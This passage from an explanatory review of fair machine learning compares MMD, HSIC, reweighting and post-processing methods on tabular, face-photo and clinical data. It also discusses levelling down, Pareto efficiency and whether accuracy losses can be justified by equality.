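Part of this advantage comes from the design of the test. The datasets have several sensitive attributes, and the new penalties covered all of them, while the HSIC implementation accepted only one. Buyl and colleagues also trained their penalties separately for each fairness criterion, whereas HSIC always targeted independence. Their penalties still did better when they measured fairness only on the attribute HSIC could use, so the number of attributes does not explain the whole advantage.

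The measure of fairness also favoured the simpler penalties. The paper's violation measure compares groups' average scores rather than their decisions at a threshold, and the difference in average scores is almost exactly what SmoothMax minimises. The violation would be zero in the earlier example where men and women had equal average scores but a 60-point gap in decisions. The experiment shows that matching averages doesn't require a kernel, but not that matching averages is enough.

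No method did well on two further criteria, predictive parity and treatment equality. Predictive parity requires people with a positive decision to be equally likely to have a positive label in every group. Treatment equality requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same across groups. HSIC and the projection penalty usually made both fairness and AUC worse on these criteria. SmoothMax never increased the violation, but it improved fairness less on new data than on the training data.

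### MMD on photographs

Jung and colleagues compare MMD with other methods, measuring equalised odds on actual decisions. Their MMD method, MFD, also uses distillation, which trains a network to imitate the features of an earlier one. The alternatives include a covariance penalty, which compares only averages, and reweighting, which weights training examples so that label and sex are unrelated in the weighted data. Another method, LBC, repeatedly adjusts such weights and retrains.

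The task is to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW, a smaller collection of face photographs. Sex is the sensitive attribute in both. Each cell gives the equalised-odds gap in percentage points, then the accuracy, both averaged over four seeds.

| Method | CelebA, blond hair | LFW, smiling |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 47.1; 95.5% | 7.7; 90.9% |
| Covariance penalty | 34.0; 94.4% | 7.0; 90.9% |
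| Reweighting | 24.2; 95.2% | 6.9; 90.9% |
| LBC | 22.6; 94.9% | 3.6; 90.7% |
| MFD (MMD and distillation) | 19.0; 94.4% | 2.2; 90.5% |
| CKD | 13.2; 93.1% | 1.9; 89.3% |

On CelebA, MFD left a much smaller gap than the covariance penalty at the same accuracy. It also left a smaller gap on an artificial dataset (15.4 points against 24.1). This is some evidence for comparing whole distributions, but the two methods also differ in their use of distillation and in the layer they act on, so these results do not isolate the effect of the kernel.

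Reweighting is a stronger alternative because it needs no extra term in the loss. On CelebA, it reduced the gap by about four-fifths as many points as MFD did, and it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, compared with 1.2 for MFD. The results cover only one setting per method, so we can't tell which would reduce the gap more at equal accuracy. MFD's advantage is clearer on LFW, where reweighting achieved little.

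CKD, proposed by Jung and colleagues, has the smallest gaps in the table, but it trains on extra photographs edited to change the person's sex. Adding such photographs to MFD reduced its CelebA gap to 14.4 points at 93.8% accuracy, close to CKD's result. The selection rule also required each method to keep at least 98% of the ordinary network's accuracy, which would be 93.6% on the CelebA test set. MFD meets this threshold. CKD does not, probably because the rule was applied to validation data.

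These comparisons support using a kernel penalty when the shape of the score distribution matters, as it does when a threshold turns scores into decisions. In the earlier experiment on Adult, a penalty on average scores nearly eliminated the difference in averages but left a 15.6-point gap in decisions. Simple reweighting and a penalty on averages still take little enough effort to try first, and a kernel penalty should be used only if it reduces the relevant gap more than they do at equal accuracy.

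### Correcting a finished model

A penalty need not shape the network during training. In FRAPPÉ, Ţifrea and colleagues use it only to learn a correction to a finished model's logits. The correction minimises

distance from the original predictions + λ × penalty

The penalty can be MMD or any other term from this literature. The correction depends on a person's features, so the system does not need that person's group when it makes a decision.

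For a family of simple models that includes linear and logistic regression, this gives exactly the same result as penalised training. The average prediction loss for these models has the form

L(θ) = F(θ) − θ · g

where F is a strictly convex function and g is a summary of the training data. The model trained without a penalty has weights θ₀, at which the gradient of L is zero, so ∇F(θ₀) = g. FRAPPÉ measures the distance of new weights from θ₀ by the Bregman divergence

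D(θ, θ₀) = F(θ) − F(θ₀) − ∇F(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Substituting g for ∇F(θ₀) gives F(θ) − θ · g plus terms that do not depend on θ. The distance therefore differs from the prediction loss only by a constant, so adding the same penalty to either gives the same best weights for every λ. In linear regression, D is the mean squared difference between the old and new predictions.

The proof does not cover neural networks, but the two approaches had similar trade-off curves in the experiments. Ţifrea and colleagues tested MinDiff for equal opportunity and two other penalties for demographic parity and equalised odds, on datasets that included Adult, COMPAS, and Communities and Crime. If correcting the output works as well as retraining the whole network, most of the benefit of a penalty in these cases does not depend on changing the hidden features. Trying another λ or criterion requires retraining only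 the correction, which can be much smaller than the original model.

Group-specific thresholds are simpler still. In the earlier example of a classifier that relies on one test result, they removed both error gaps and lowered accuracy by about one point.

Cruz and Hardt (2024), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this kind of post-processing in thousands of model evaluations on tabular data. Its trade-off curve matched or beat every other method they could evaluate. They attribute contrary claims in earlier papers to two mistakes: comparing methods built on different underlying models, and comparing methods that leave different amounts of unfairness. A more accurate starting model can make a fairness method look better even if the method adds nothing.

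This is a serious challenge to penalties on tabular data. But unlike penalties, thresholds use each person's group at the time of the decision, which may be impractical or illegal. In those cases, the relevant comparison for penalised training is a correction like FRAPPÉ's.

### Who gains and who loses when a gap closes

A fairness gap of zero does not show how the groups became equal. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of the positive cases in group A and 60% in group B. All the results below have a gap of zero.

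| True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Who is better or worse off |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | B gains |
| 70% | 70% | B gains, A loses |
| 60% | 60% | A loses |
| 50% | 50% | Both lose |

Philosophers call the last two cases levelling down. Penalised training can lead to them because the penalty falls whenever the gap between groups narrows, even if no group benefits. Suppose two groups of equal size have prediction losses of 0.30 and 0.40, the penalty is the difference between them, and the only alternative is a model with a loss of 0.45 for both. The objective is 0.35 + 0.10λ for the first model and 0.45 for the second. When λ exceeds 1, the second model has the lower objective, even though it is worse for both groups.

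A model is Pareto efficient if no other available model lowers one group's loss without raising another's. Minimising a positively weighted sum of the groups' losses always gives such a model, because lowering one group's loss without raising another's would lower the sum. Adding a fairness penalty to the sum can produce a model that is not Pareto efficient.

*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* demonstrates the problem using logistic regression on three samples of American employment data. As the penalty weight increased, the losses for men and women moved well away from the best combinations available, so a different model could have reduced the loss for one sex without increasing it for the other. The penalty, which was neither MMD nor HSIC, averaged the squared difference in predictions over pairs of one man and one woman, with more weight on pairs whose true labels matched. That average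 includes the spread of predictions within each sex, so it is positive even when men and women have identical distributions of predictions. It therefore keeps pushing everyone's predictions together after the groups match, which MMD does not do, so the experiment probably overstates the loss that an MMD penalty would cause.

The CelebA results are more favourable, although Jung and colleagues do not report each group's rates. MFD cut the gap by 28 points while accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The gap must be among blond people, because a 47-point gap among everyone else would be incompatible with 95.5% accuracy. In the training set, blond men make up about 0.9% of the images and blond women about 14%. If MFD had closed the gap only by missing more blond women, those errors alone would have lowered overall accuracy by about 3.9 points, more than the 1.2 observed.

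If accuracy on people who are not blond stayed the same, the figures imply that MFD recognised about 19 percentage points more of the blond men and 9 points fewer of the blond women. If that accuracy fell, as it might when a network becomes more likely to label men blond, the loss for blond women was less than that. So most of the improvement probably came from the group on which the original network performed poorly.

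The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. In *An empirical characterization of fair machine learning for clinical risk prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2021) trained models on several healthcare databases with penalties, including MMD, on differences between groups' predictions. The penalties worsened several measures of performance within nearly all the groups. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) compared nine methods, including MMD matching. The methods that made performance more equal did so by making it worse for every group.

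The causes of the original gaps may explain the difference. An ordinary network trained on CelebA misses blond men partly because it uses sex as a clue to hair colour. Their hair is still visible in the photographs, so a penalty that discourages the use of this clue can make the network use better evidence. If a disease is harder to detect in one group because the records are incomplete or the scans less informative, a penalty can't supply the missing information. The easiest way to equalise the groups is then for the network to use less of the information it has about the other groups.

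### Whether equality can justify the loss

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups have a disease, and a model detects 90% of cases in group A and 80% in group B. It misses 300 people. A penalised model that detects 75% in both groups has no gap but misses 500 people, including 50 more from group B, which was already worse off. The additional missed cases in group A don't benefit anyone in group B. If everyone who needs the resulting care can receive it, this is a strong reason to reject the penalised model.

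The argument is weaker when people compete for a limited number of places. If an employer can hire only 100 people, rejecting someone from one group makes room for someone else, so a less accurate model may still improve the prospects of the disadvantaged group. Equal treatment may also matter for its own sake, or because people need it to trust a court or public agency. Someone who holds this view can accept some loss of accuracy, but has to say how much.

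Biased labels make the loss harder to measure, because a better model can look less accurate against them, as in the earlier promotion example. The prediction loss can also rise without changing any decision, for example when every score moves closer to the threshold, although this would matter to a doctor who reads the score as a probability.

One alternative is minimax fairness, which minimises the loss of the worst-served group and allows any remaining gap between groups. Other groups' losses may rise only if this lowers the worst-served group's loss. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* describes a common objection, that with many groups the method may concentrate too heavily on one. The paper's own method, BADR, searches over weights on the groups' losses to find the Pareto-efficient model with the smallest value of a chosen fairness measure.

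BADR's results suggest how much fairness is available without giving up efficiency. On 102 employment and commuting datasets, it lowered average unfairness on test data by 14%, from 0.343 with equal weights on the groups to 0.295, while accuracy stayed at about 76%. Minimax fairness lowered it only to 0.337. These values use the same pairwise measure as the penalty in the employment experiment, so they do not show the size of gaps in decisions. Most of the measured unfairness remained, and reducing it further would require better data, a different kind of model, or a willingness to make some group's predictions worse than they need to be.
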